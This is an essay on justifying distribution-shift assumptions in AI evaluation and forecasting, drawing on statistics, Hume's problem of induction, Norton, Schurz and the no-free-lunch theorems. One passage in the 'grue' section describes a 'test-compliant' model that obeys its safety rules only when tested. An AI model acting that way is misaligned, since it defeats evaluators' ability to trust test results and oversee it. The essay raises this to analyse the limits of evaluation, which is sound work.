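# Justifying Assumptions about Distribution Shift in AI Evaluation and Forecasting

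## What is assumed when a result is carried over to new conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone gathered evidence about a system and those in which they want to apply it. In statistics and machine learning, a "distribution" is the set of probabilities with which different cases occur. Suppose a developer tests a language model on a thousand exam questions in March, and a hospital starts using it in June. The hospital's questions come from different people and cover different subjects, and staff act on the answers. The March score is evidence of how well the model will work at the hospital only if the two situations are alike in the ways that affect the score. Almost every use of an AI test result depends on an assumption like this, as does every trend line extended into next year, and people often don't write the assumption down.

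The *test conditions* are the inputs, users, tools, time and setting in which the evidence was produced. The *target conditions* are the deployment, or the future, that a claim is about. *External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, list four kinds of outside conditions: other populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows. Workflow is easy to overlook. A model that drafts memos for a lawyer who checks every citation works in different conditions from the same model drafting for a lawyer who checks none, even if the prompts are identical.

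### One system in new conditions, or many systems over time

People carry AI evidence forward in two ways, and the assumptions differ.

An evaluation inference applies a system's result to the same system in new conditions, and it usually has more steps than it seems to. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a common chain: a model scores well on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), someone reads the score as general reasoning ability, someone else expects a product built on the model to do professional work, and a manager expects human reviewers to catch what goes wrong. Each step needs its own evidence, even when the previous step is well supported. In one of the paper's examples, vendors of legal-research tools advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented facts or sources) because the tools retrieved documents to base their answers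 on. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A forecasting inference takes a pattern across several systems and applies it to later ones. For example, a forecaster might plot the scores of ten successive models against their release dates, fit a line, and extend it to next year. Each model is a single case, so the forecaster has a sample of ten, while an evaluator may have thousands of cases. The forecaster also can't directly check whether next year's model will follow the line, because that model does not exist yet, and can only look for indirect evidence or wait. An evaluator who doubts that exam questions resemble hospital questions can collect some hospital questions and compare them. Predicting what a future model will do in a hospital requires inferring both from earlier models to later ones and from test conditions to hospital conditions.

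### What can shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for an outcome, which may be the correct answer, a category such as "harmful", or simply whether the model got the case right. The probability of meeting a given pair under test conditions splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely each outcome is given that input. Their product is the joint distribution $P(x,y)$. $Q$ denotes the same quantities under target conditions. Distribution shift means that $Q(x,y)$ differs from $P(x,y)$, so at least one of the two factors must differ.

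A result is easiest to carry over when the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same distribution and knowing how one case turned out does not help to predict another. Suppose a test author generates a large pool of arithmetic problems from one template and splits 1,000 of them at random into two halves. Because the split is random, a model that scores 88% on the first half will score within about four points of that on the second half 95% of the time. But its score on the second half is no evidence of how it will do on problems written by someone else. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, therefore insist on separating this kind of testing from deployment, where the cases may come from another source.

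Exchangeability is a weaker condition. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its joint probability. For example, the outcomes of fifty questions set by an examiner of unknown strictness can be exchangeable without being independent. A run of failures suggests a strict examiner and lowers expectations for the rest, but the order of the questions carries no information. It is often more natural for an evaluator to ask about exchangeability, that is, whether it would matter if a test case and a deployed case traded places. Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* describes dataset shift in these terms, as Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who held that probabilities are only states of belief, might have done. On this account, de Finetti could treat the training data as exchangeable and the test data as exchangeable, but not the two together.

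A forecaster who believes in a trend cannot treat the ten models as exchangeable, because a trend means that their order matters. The forecaster instead treats something derived from the scores as exchangeable, perhaps the yearly growth rates or the scatter around the trend line, and choosing between these is already a substantive assumption.

Three kinds of shift have standard names.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so $Q(x) \neq P(x)$ but $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. This happens when a coding assistant is tested mostly on Python and then used mostly for Fortran, if it performs as well on each language as it did before. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares the prompts in instruction-tuning data (examples from which a model learns to follow requests)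 with the prompts users send after release, and reports that natural shifts between them correlate with worse performance. This correlation does not show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes stayed the same.

In *label shift*, the proportions of the outcomes change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same ($Q(y) \neq P(y)$ but $Q(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$). For example, a filter might catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, about 95% of its flags are correct. In live traffic, where perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% are correct, even though the filter and the two kinds of request are the same. Anyone who knows the new proportions can correct for the shift with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains.

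Under *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checks five widely used factuality benchmarks for such changes. Its drift score, which measures how far the reference answers to time-sensitive questions have departed from current facts, ranges from about 24% to about 64%, so a model with up-to-date knowledge is marked wrong for giving current answers. Concept shift can also come from a change of graders. Gruber and colleagues cite a comparison of experts coding the same occupations, in which experts at different institutes agreed 57% of the time, compared with roughly 71% and 84% for pairs of experts within a single institute.

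Data often do not reveal which kind of shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. An evaluator who sees only that the incoming prompts have changed has to choose between the two on other grounds, and they call for different corrections. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the names of the shifts "diagnostic language, not guarantees", which seems right because labeling a change "covariate shift" does not ensure that $P(y \mid x)$ has stayed the same.

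Some shifts do not matter. Corfield imagines a set of handwritten digits in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. Most people would ignore the difference because they know something about handwriting. They would be much less confident in ignoring it if the same percentages were attached to meaningless labels.

### Reweighting a test score

If a shift really is covariate shift, a test result can be corrected without grading a single new case. Let $r(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$, and let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the frequencies of that input under test and target conditions. Then

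$$\text{target error} = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x)$$

The right-hand side is the test error with each case weighted by $q(x)/p(x)$, so inputs that are twice as common in deployment as in the test count double. It is derived by multiplying and dividing by $p(x)$, which requires two conditions. First, $r(x)$ must be the same on both sides, which an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$ guarantees. Second, $p(x)$ must be above zero wherever $q(x)$ is, or the ratio is undefined. This second condition is *coverage*, which statisticians also call overlap or support. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states the two as separate assumptions and credits the method to Shimodaira's work of 2000. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) applies the method to language models to produce scores weighted for a particular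 deployment. It defines its target distribution as a new mix of cases with the old relation between case and outcome, so it assumes the first condition before using any data.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and easy cases make up 80% of the test but 40% of the cases in deployment.

| Conditions | Share easy | Share hard | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Overall accuracy |
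|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 20% | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Deployment, new mix only | 40% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 74% |
| Deployment, new mix and lower accuracy on hard cases | 40% | 60% | 95% | 45% | 65% |

Reweighting gets from the first row to the second. Easy cases are half as common in deployment as in the test, so each receives a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Hard cases are three times as common, so each receives 0.6/0.2 = 3. To calculate these weights, the evaluator needed only a count of easy and hard cases from the deployment. In a test of 1,000 questions, the model got 760 easy ones and 120 hard ones right, so the weighted total is 0.5 × 760 + 3 × 120 = 740, or 74%.

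Now suppose the third row is correct. The hospital's hard cases are harder than the test's, and the model gets only 45% of them right. The evaluator still computes 74%, because every number in the calculation comes from either the test or the count of inputs, and neither has changed. This estimate is nine points too high, and refining the weights won't reveal the error. Grading some deployed cases would, because a hundred hard ones give a standard error of about five points, and the model's accuracy on them is fifteen points below its accuracy on the test's hard cases.

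Reweighting cannot correct a failure of coverage, where deployment includes a kind of case that the test left out. Suppose one deployed case in ten comes with a photograph, the test had no photographs, and the other nine-tenths keep the 40:60 mix. The weight for photographs would be 0.1/0, which is undefined. The cases that the test did cover contribute 0.9 × 74 = 66.6 points of accuracy, and the photographs contribute between zero and ten more, so overall accuracy is between 66.6% and 76.6%. Adding more test questions without photographs would not narrow that range. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) gives the general rule that where the target has cases and the source has none, no estimator that uses only source samples can recover the target. An evaluator who drops the photographs and rescales the rest will report 74%, which assumes that the model handles photographs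 as well as it handles everything else on average. That may be true, but the test contains no evidence for it.

Thin coverage also makes the reweighted estimate noisier. By a common rule of thumb (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 1,000 questions above give an estimate about as precise as 500 questions drawn from the deployment itself would. If the test had been 98% easy, each of its 20 hard questions would carry a weight of 30, and those 20 answers would determine 60% of the final score. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) derives the same effect, with noise increasing as the source covers less of the target population.

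### The two conditions pull against each other

The example describes inputs only as "easy" or "hard", which caused the problem in the third row. "Hard" was too coarse a category for accuracy to stay the same between the test author's cases and the hospital's. The obvious fix is to describe inputs in more detail, for example by medical specialty, length, and how much the patient left out. Gruber and colleagues consider a general version of this fix, in which $z$ is whatever affects the outcome but does not appear in $x$. Variables are moved from $z$ into $x$ until the relation between $x$ and the outcome is the same in both environments. They concede that this has little practical value, since people rarely know all the variables they would need to include and can measure even fewer.

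Each added variable makes the first condition easier to believe but the second harder to meet, because a finer description leaves more kinds of input that the test never contained. Corfield points out the limiting case, in which the inputs include the place and time of observation and all learning faces covariate shift. Coverage then fails completely, because no test already run includes a case from next year. To use the test at all, someone has to remove a variable and assume that it makes no difference, an assumption the data cannot justify.

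One could assume that the new conditions match the old ones in every respect. The statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, defending sample surveys in 1897, compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one. If everything drawn from the two so far shows the same composition, he argued, one may infer the unknown contents of the large barrel from the small one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the hope behind this the universal representativeness ideal, a match on every variable, and argue that no sample can achieve it. People who reason from AI tests and trends seldom claim this much explicitly, but they often rely on a *uniformity premise*, the general assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. David Hume doubted that anyone could justify this premise without circularity.

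The alternative is to rely on a list of specific assumptions. A *specific assumption* is a stated claim that test and target conditions are alike in one respect, for example that hospital staff ask questions in the languages the test used, or that the graders applied the standard a physician would apply. Each can be checked against its own evidence, and one can be false while the others hold. But such a list is never complete, and anyone who stops adding to it seems to be assuming that the remaining differences do not matter, which sounds much like the uniformity premise. This leaves open whether the inference from test to target should rest on one broad premise or a list of narrow ones.

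## One general premise or many specific ones

The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify the uniformity premise, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and then more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). If he was right, a hospital has no better reason to rely on a March test score than Hume had to expect his next loaf of bread to nourish him. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument also defeats a list of specific assumptions.

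### Hume's argument

Hume considered inferences of a simple form. All the bread that anyone has observed has been nourishing, so the next loaf will be too. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, and Hume wanted to know what reasoning leads from one to the other. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* runs roughly as follows:

1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
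2. Any argument for this premise is either demonstrative (it makes no appeal to experience, like a proof in mathematics) or probable (it reasons from experience).
3. A demonstrative argument can only prove something whose denial is a contradiction. But it "implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change," so no demonstrative argument establishes the premise.
4. A probable argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it already relies on the premise and cannot support it without circularity.
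5. There is therefore no argument for the premise, and no chain of reasoning from the observed loaves to the next one.
6. An inference without such a chain is not justified.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume intended step 6. Don Garrett and David Owen read him as making a claim about how the mind works, and Hume himself said that people expect the future to resemble the past out of custom or habit. But most philosophers have responded to the skeptical version. That version is the relevant one for evaluators, because they cannot reasonably defend a deployment by appealing to habit.

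Answering step 4 by citing induction's good track record is circular. Suppose benchmark scores correctly predicted how each of the last twenty models would perform in deployment. This is excellent evidence about those twenty models, but applying it to the twenty-first assumes that the twenty-first resembles them. Some philosophers accept this kind of circularity because the argument only uses an inductive rule and never states the rule's reliability as a premise. But Wesley Salmon pointed out that terrible rules can be defended in the same way. For example, the rule "expect the opposite of what has usually happened" has usually failed, so applying the rule to its own record implies that it will succeed next time. David Papineau, who defends the circular argument for induction, concedes that it will not persuade a skeptic and values it as a consistency check on what people already believe.

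Probability theory seems to offer a way around step 3, since one might prove only that the next loaf will *probably* be nourishing. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for this. After $k$ successes in $N$ trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{k+1}{N+2}$$

For a model that got 880 of 1,000 test questions right, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of getting the next one right at 881/1002, or about 88%. The derivation assumes that the questions are independent draws from a source with one fixed success rate, and that every possible rate is equally likely at the start. If question 1,001 comes from the hospital, the assumption of a fixed rate is in doubt. De Finetti showed that if someone regards an infinite sequence of cases as exchangeable, their probabilities behave as if the cases were independent draws from a source with an unknown rate. But the Stanford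 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way of formalizing Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. The mathematics makes this assumption precise but doesn't justify it. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning raise the same difficulty for learning algorithms.

### Which pattern continues?

The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others, and even a proof of the uniformity premise would not establish which. For example, having been under 40 on every birthday so far is no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one.

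In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with an invented word, "grue." An object is grue if it is green when observed before some future time $t$, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. For an emerald first examined after $t$, "all emeralds are green" predicts green and "all emeralds are grue" predicts blue. The uniformity premise supports both predictions equally, because each extends a pattern that has held without exception.

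The problem that "grue" illustrates also arises with ordinary patterns, whose definitions don't mention a date. Suppose the longest task that AI models could complete took a skilled person two hours in one year, four hours in the next and eight in the year after that. If the length doubles every year, the next two values are 16 and 32 hours. If the yearly gain instead grows by two hours each time (2, 4, 6, 8), they are 14 and 22 hours. Both patterns fit the three observations exactly, and under both the future resembles the past. To choose between them, a forecaster has to know something about what drives the growth.

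AI also has closer analogues of "grue". Call a model "test-compliant" if it follows its safety rules during tests and breaks them otherwise. A test-compliant model passes every test that a rule-following model passes, so no number of such tests can distinguish the two. Nobody expects emeralds to change color on a particular date, because nothing known about emeralds would make the date matter. A language model, however, receives information about its situation in the prompt, and its behavior can depend on that information, so a real model may be test-compliant.

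### A shift of quantifiers

Elliott Sober, in 1988, and Samir Okasha, in 2005, argued that Hume's first step contains a logical slip. Let $I$ range over inductive inferences and $U$ over assumptions about the world, and let $D(I,U)$ mean that inference $I$ depends on assumption $U$. Goodman's example and others like it support this claim:

$$\forall I\,\exists U\; D(I,U)$$

In words, every inductive inference depends on some assumption. Hume needs a stronger claim:

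$$\exists U\,\forall I\; D(I,U)$$

The stronger claim is that all inductive inferences depend on one common assumption. It entails the weaker claim that each inductive inference depends on some assumption, but the reverse does not hold, just as the fact that every exam paper has a grader does not mean that one person graded them all.

Hume needs the stronger claim because his charge of circularity holds only if defending the premise relies on that *same* premise. If each inference has its own assumption, that need not happen. Suppose an evaluator assumes, based on a sample of logged prompts, that hospital staff write their questions in the languages the test used. Relying on the sample assumes that the logging software records every prompt. The evidence for this is a trial in which someone sent prompts in several languages and checked that they all appeared in the log. One can keep asking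 for further evidence, but so far no claim has been used to support itself.

The charge needs some care, because a common assumption is easy to construct. Joining all the specific assumptions with "or" produces a statement that every inference depends on, since an inference that requires one of the assumptions also requires that at least one of them be true. But this statement amounts to little more than "the world is regular in some respect," which does not license any particular inference. Joining the assumptions with "and" produces a statement that licenses every inference, but no inference needs all of it. Inferring that bread will nourish us, for example, does not require an assumption about how a hospital logs its prompts. Hume's argument requires a single assumption that every inference needs and that is strong enough to license each of them, and Sober and Okasha can consistently deny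 that there is one.

### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, built an account of induction on specific assumptions alone. He compares two inferences:

- Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemists accept the inference about bismuth after measuring a few samples, but the inference about wax is weak even though it has the same form. Norton explains the difference by a fact about the subject matter. Samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He calls a fact that licenses an inference its *material postulate* and claims that all induction works this way, with no rule that applies everywhere. Elements do have exceptions. Sulfur comes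 in several forms with different melting points, so someone who knows about elements also knows how an inference about them could fail.

Norton argues that no premise can both cover every induction and be useful. The world is uniform in only a few respects, and a universal premise has to leave them vague because specifying them would stop it from covering every induction. Bertrand Russell, for example, proposed postulates for scientific inference, one of which denied that causes act at a distance. Norton points out that if all induction needed Russell's postulates, induction would be impossible in any universe where causes do act at a distance. W. V. Quine's response to "grue", that "green" picks out a natural kind and "grue" does not, has a similar problem. It may well be right, but scientists identify natural kinds from the central terms of their current theories, so Quine's answer relies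 on specific scientific knowledge.

On this view, we make an induction safer by learning more facts about its subject. A chemist learns little about wax in general by melting another hundred candles from the same box, but learns a lot by finding out what the candles contain. An AI model's name is like "bismuth" if the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), instructions and tools fixed. Two copies will then behave alike on the same inputs, apart from randomness in how they generate text, so a result from one carries over to the other. If the provider changes any of these but keeps the name, the name is like "wax" and covers a mixture of different systems. Even a bismuth-like name guarantees only that the system stays the same, so it doesn't justify an inference from exam questions to hospital questions.

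### Where does the chain of assumptions end?

Each material postulate needs support, and the obvious objection is that this support will be inductive too. Sober, one of the philosophers who found the quantifier shift, raised this problem himself and did not think that finding the shift rescued induction. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* quotes Sober's example of a person who must say why past observations support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. The person cites a theory of planetary motion, not the uniformity of nature, and supports this theory with other observations and other background theories. But Sober finds no stage at which current observations alone support a belief about anything beyond the here and now. He concludes that the dependence of evidence on background theory "sustains Hume's skeptical thesis, but not the argument he constructed on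 its behalf."

Thomas Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, sharpened the objection. Just before people acquired their first piece of inductive knowledge, they knew their observations, whatever they could deduce from these, and whatever they could know without experience. According to Norton's theory, they could infer more only if they already knew a material postulate. But people learned by induction that samples of an element are uniform, and Kelly notes that induction played some part in how people came to know every other material postulate Norton offers as an example. A postulate that only reported observations would not let anyone infer anything beyond them. The first piece of inductive knowledge would therefore require an earlier one, which is impossible.

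Norton suggested in 2003 that the chain of support might end in brute facts of experience. John Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, found this inadequate because Norton's local inductions involve general principles that themselves need support. His alternative is a sophisticated form of hypothetico-deduction, in which scientists derive predictions from a hypothesis and test them.

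Norton's later reply makes two main points. First, he argues that scientists can begin by adopting the assumption they need as a hypothesis, using it provisionally and looking for evidence for it later. If they find none, they must give up whatever they inferred from it. Second, he denies that the chain of justification leads to ever more general premises. His example is the conservation of energy. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann von Helmholtz explained the case for it by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents one at a time. Each had its own experiments behind it, and the results supported one another. Norton thinks that a mature science consists of many interlocking relations of support like these, including some circles. He regards a circle as harmless unless someone shows that it produces a contradiction or leaves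 the theory undetermined.

The reply about provisional hypotheses answers the charge that induction can never start. It is also good advice for evaluators, who can write an assumption down, act on it cautiously, and test it. But until the evidence comes in, the conclusion is as provisional as the hypothesis, so the reply doesn't answer Kelly's question of how anyone comes to *know* something by induction. Norton objects that Kelly has turned a claim about logic into one about what people know. On Norton's account, a fact can license an inference even if the person drawing it doesn't know the fact. This may be correct as logic, but a hospital cannot base its decision to use a model on a fact that nobody there knows, so evaluators face Kelly's version of the problem.

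The tangle is a partial answer. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn claim that the assumptions behind local inductions inevitably become more general as we trace them back. The hospital example gives reason to doubt this, since a claim about logging software is no more general than a claim about the languages staff use. But a skeptic can grant Norton the entire network and ask why it should hold tomorrow, when every observation in it comes from the past. Norton replies that biologists never found a vital spirit that makes matter alive, and stopped looking once they understood the many processes that together make up life. Likewise, he says, induction has no justification beyond the many particular ones that science provides. This seems a good reason to stop worrying about the conservation of energy, though it shifts Hume's question without answering it. The reply also works only where the network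 exists, and an evaluator with three assumptions and weak evidence for each does not have one.

Marc Lange objects that scientists can make good inductions with hardly any network of background facts. Kelly cites a 2002 article in which Lange collected historical examples, especially from astronomy and macroecology (the study of large-scale patterns in the distribution of species). In Lange's view, the scientists worked in contexts that were "remarkably theoretically barren," yet they were right to project the regularities they had observed onto new cases. If so, local background facts cannot be all that justifies induction. A defender of Norton could treat these projections as provisional hypotheses, and Norton does allow that justification may be only partial in the early stages of a science. But that means denying that the scientists were fully justified at the time, which is the point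 in dispute. Showing that a projection later held up would not settle the dispute, because an unjustified guess can also turn out to be correct.

The dispute matters for AI evaluation because, unlike with chemical elements, there is no established theory of which properties of a language model stay constant across different kinds of prompts. If Lange is right, a stable pattern across many varied tests deserves some trust even when nobody can explain it, whereas if Norton is right, it is only a hypothesis until someone finds the fact that explains it. Lange's view seems closer to how people reasonably treat such patterns, but it doesn't specify how much trust they deserve, and the "grue" example shows that a record without exceptions can't determine this alone.

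Okasha responds to the regress more modestly, writing that "perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This has some merit, because a circular argument offers no independent evidence, while each step in a regress can bring in new observations that might have counted against the conclusion. Still, if every step depends on the next for its support, it is hard to see where the support comes from, and Schurz and Thorn think the regress leads to as much skepticism as the circle.

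Okasha has also argued that Hume's problem arises only for people who follow fixed inductive rules, and that people who update their degrees of belief on evidence, as Bayesians recommend, need not follow any. This reply mostly moves the problem elsewhere, because Bayesian updating is itself a rule that all such inferences share, and its results depend on the probabilities a person starts with. Kelly notes that these starting probabilities then already contain the optimistic assumption about the world. In *Bayesianism and the Traditional Problem of Induction*, Okasha (2005) agrees that Bayesianism does not solve Hume's problem, but argues that the skeptical challenge cannot simply be applied to degrees of belief. Even if he is right, an evaluator who is 70% confident that the hospital resembles the test still has to explain why the figure is not 30%.

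### Following whoever has done best

Schurz has proposed a defense of induction that does not assume uniformity in any form. Suppose several methods make predictions, round after round, and everyone can see how well each one did. The methods could include fitting a trend, asking an expert, or consulting a fortune-teller. Schurz's *meta-induction* applies induction to the methods and predicts a weighted average of their predictions, with more weight on those that have done better. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, give the version with exponential weights. With $m$ methods, the prediction for round $n+1$ is

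$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\eta s_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}}$$

Here $p_i$ is method $i$'s prediction and $s_i$ is its total success so far, with each round scored between 0 and 1. For example, if two methods have scored 15 and 10 after 20 rounds, then $\eta$ is about 0.51, and the better one gets about 93% of the weight.

The method comes with a guarantee. After $n$ rounds, its average success trails that of the best available method by at most

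$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chose, provided that the loss function (the formula that penalizes errors) is convex. The gap shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, because the weights adjust if a method that used to do well begins to fail.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the number of rounds. With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, meta-induction trails the best method by at most 8.5 percentage points. Someone who forecasts AI progress once a year will have only ten rounds after a decade, and with the same ten methods the limit is then 85 points, which is almost no guarantee.

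A more basic limit is that meta-induction may be unreliable even though it is optimal among the available methods. If all ten methods do badly in a new hospital, their weighted average may do badly too, without contradicting the theorem. Meta-induction also requires someone to find out the correct prediction after each round, so it does not help with outcomes that nobody observes.

Schurz also argues that meta-induction favors inductive methods because they have been more successful so far than methods such as fortune-telling. He concludes that this justifies ordinary induction without circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tom Sterkenburg's objection that the theorem supports following the weighted average, but supports following ordinary induction at most for the next round, and only if induction's lead is large enough that the average nearly coincides with induction's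 prediction.

Spelda and Stritecky apply the idea to machine learning. They distinguish a model's inferences about individual cases from people's judgment that a new environment matches the test. They argue that when the environment is unstable, nobody can show such judgments to be reliable without circular reasoning, and that people should instead choose among training methods by how well each has coped with past changes. This is a sensible way to choose a method, but the hospital wanted to know whether 88% accuracy would carry over to its own patients, and it could be guaranteed the best available method without learning that.

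### The extrapolator's circle

Checking specific assumptions raises a circularity problem separate from the one Hume's skeptic raises. Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science, calls it the extrapolator's circle. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they cannot ethically test them on people. The results apply to people only if rats and people respond alike. But if toxicologists can establish that only by already knowing how people respond, they don't need the rat tests.

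Evaluators face the same circularity. Grading a hundred of the hospital's hard cases would reveal the drop in accuracy, but it would also estimate that accuracy directly, so the evaluator would no longer need the test for that estimate. Evaluators use a test because deployed cases are expensive to grade or don't exist yet, and those same conditions make it hardest to check whether the test applies.

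Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. He proposes first working out the mechanism in the system that researchers can study, then comparing it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. A late stage is often the best one to compare, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome will show up there. His example is aflatoxin, a mold toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. The liver turns it into a compound that binds to DNA, and mice neutralize this compound far more effectively than rats do. Researchers can therefore study how human livers process the toxin, without giving anyone cancer, to find out which animal is the better model for people.

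This avoids the circularity in the aflatoxin case, since the researchers learn that rats are the better guide without first learning how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people. It still relies on induction, because the judgment that species are likely to differ at one stage and not at another comes from experience with other chemicals and animals, and that judgment could be wrong for aflatoxin. This would not satisfy Hume's skeptic, but Steel was addressing a different problem, and a toxicologist can examine the judgment like any other specific assumption.

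The method is harder to use on AI systems. A hospital can fairly easily compare some stages of its workflow with the test by measuring how long the questions are, how often staff leave out a relevant symptom, and how often they overrule the model's answer. Frequent overruling suggests that something differs from the test, but it could also mean that staff distrust a model that is usually right. If staff rarely overrule the model, that may be only because nobody is checking its answers. Toxicologists know which comparison to make because they know the steps by which aflatoxin damages DNA. Most language model errors have no similar explanation, so an evaluator who leaves out a comparison is often guessing that it would have made no difference.

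## What learning theory can guarantee under shift

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that proves guarantees for methods that learn from data. An evaluator who cannot explain a model's errors might look to it for a guarantee that holds whatever the explanation is. Its useful results all depend on assumptions about the world, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a guarantee that makes none.

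### Three mornings of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. A predictor is any rule that turns the record so far into a guess. There are $2^7 = 128$ predictors, because a rule must give a guess for each of seven possible records (an empty one, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN).

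Here are the errors of two opposite predictors, both of which guess T on the first morning:

| History | Errors of "same as yesterday" | Errors of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both predictors make no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on one. The other 126 predictors have the same spread, because for any predictor, each pattern of hits and misses, such as right, wrong, right, comes from exactly one history. The first guess and whether it was right determine the first day's outcome, which determines the second guess, and so on. The eight patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. If every history has probability 1/8, every predictor is wrong half the time on average, the same as tossing a coin.

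A second version is closer to AI testing. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried the six kinds that are not both hot and bright, and all six were bad. Each of the two hot, bright kinds could be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. Any method of predicting these two kinds from the six results gets both right in one outcome, only one right in two outcomes, and neither right in the remaining outcome. An evaluator is in the same position with kinds of prompt that the test left out.

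David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first theorems of this type in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms, including cross-validation, are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, an analyst repeatedly sets aside part of the data, tests several methods on it, and picks the one that does best. On Wolpert's reading, this has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst.

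### Does the averaging assume the conclusion?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. After two tasty breakfasts, TTT and TTN are still equally likely, so the chance of a third is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a thousand. Laplace's rule of succession instead makes every success *rate* equally likely, which puts the chance of a third tasty breakfast at 3/4. With Laplace's weights, "same as yesterday" is wrong 39% of the time and "opposite of yesterday" 61%. The two rules are therefore equivalent because of the equal weights on histories, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept.

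In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) rejects this account of his theorems. He writes that they don't assume equal weights describe the universe or represent anyone's ignorance. He regards them as a tool for finding out which features of a learning method can support guarantees without assumptions. He also argues that pointing out that real histories are not equally likely doesn't help unless one can say which are more likely. This seems right, because histories are not equally likely in a world that favors TTT or in one that favors TNT, but copying yesterday works better in the first and reversing it works better in the second.

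Wolpert also proves the same result for an average over all possible weightings. If one method beats another under some weightings, it does correspondingly worse under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging the weightings equally makes the same disputed assumption, now about the weightings. Laplace's weights, which treat all success rates as equally likely, are not a neutral default either. Schurz favors them, but Wolpert claims that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict them.

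The two sides agree on a good deal. Wolpert never claimed that algorithms perform equally well in practice, and he accepts that there are "free lunches". He counts Schurz's meta-induction as one, because its guarantee is only relative to the methods it draws on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker theorem that needs no weights. For every method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well, so no such method is best everywhere.

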